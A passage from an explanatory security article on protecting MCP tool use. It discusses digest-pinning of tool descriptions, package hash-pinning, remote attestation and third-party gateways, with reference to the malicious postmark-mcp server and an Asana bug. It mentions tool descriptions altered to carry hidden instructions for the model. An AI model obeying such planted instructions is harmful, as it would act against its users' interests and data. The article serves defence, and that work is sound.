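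Clients can detect this without the server's help. When the user approves a tool, the client stores

d = H(name, description, input schema, annotations)

and asks again if a later listing gives a different digest. This would catch a new description with hidden instructions for the model. It would not catch a new line of code behind an unchanged description, which is all that postmark-mcp needed.

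For a local server, the client can hash the package itself and refuse any other version until someone has reviewed it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends pinning versions by hash in this way. Someone has to review each update, which delays security fixes. Pinning also wouldn't have protected anyone who first installed postmark-mcp at version 1.0.16, because they would have pinned the malicious version.

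With a remote server, the client never receives the code. A partial substitute is remote attestation, which uses special hardware to prove which program a server is running. This can reveal that an operator has switched programs, but not that the program has a bug. If Asana's bug was there from the first release, attestation would have confirmed that the server was running the expected code, which was faulty.

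### A gateway run by a third party

A company with hundreds of employees and several client applications can't expect each person to do all this. It can instead send every call through a gateway, which applies the company's rules in one place, as a policy proxy does. The gateway can keep the list of approved servers, compare tool descriptions and remove data that a server doesn't need. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends gateways for central logging. After Asana's notice, a central log would have helped a company find out what its own assistants had fetched, though only Asana could know what other companies' assistants had received.

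A gateway between the client and postmark-mcp receives the call the user approved, before the server adds the blind copy. To catch that copy, the gateway would have to sit between postmark-mcp and Postmark's service and compare the outgoing message with the approved call.

If an outside firm runs the gateway, it can typically read every call and result, and it may hold access tokens for all the connected services. It also takes on the duties of any MCP proxy, including keeping separate consent records for each client. MCP now lets a server choose arguments to be copied into a request's headers, so a gateway can apply a rule about the region, for example, without parsing the database query. A gateway that decrypts the traffic can still read the query.

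A rough calculation shows when the trade is worthwhile. Suppose a company uses n services, each with probability p of a serious leak in a year. The gateway prevents a share d of those leaks, but has its own probability g of a failure that exposes all n services. Ignoring overlaps, the expected number of exposed services falls from np to

np(1 − d) + ng,

which is an improvement only if g < dp. With p = 2% and a gateway that prevents a quarter of leaks, g has to be below 0.5%, so the gateway must be at least four times as reliable as the servers behind it. Even then, its failures are worse when they come, because they expose everything at once. A gateway that serves many companies also has to keep their data apart, and a mix-up there could involve every service they have connected.
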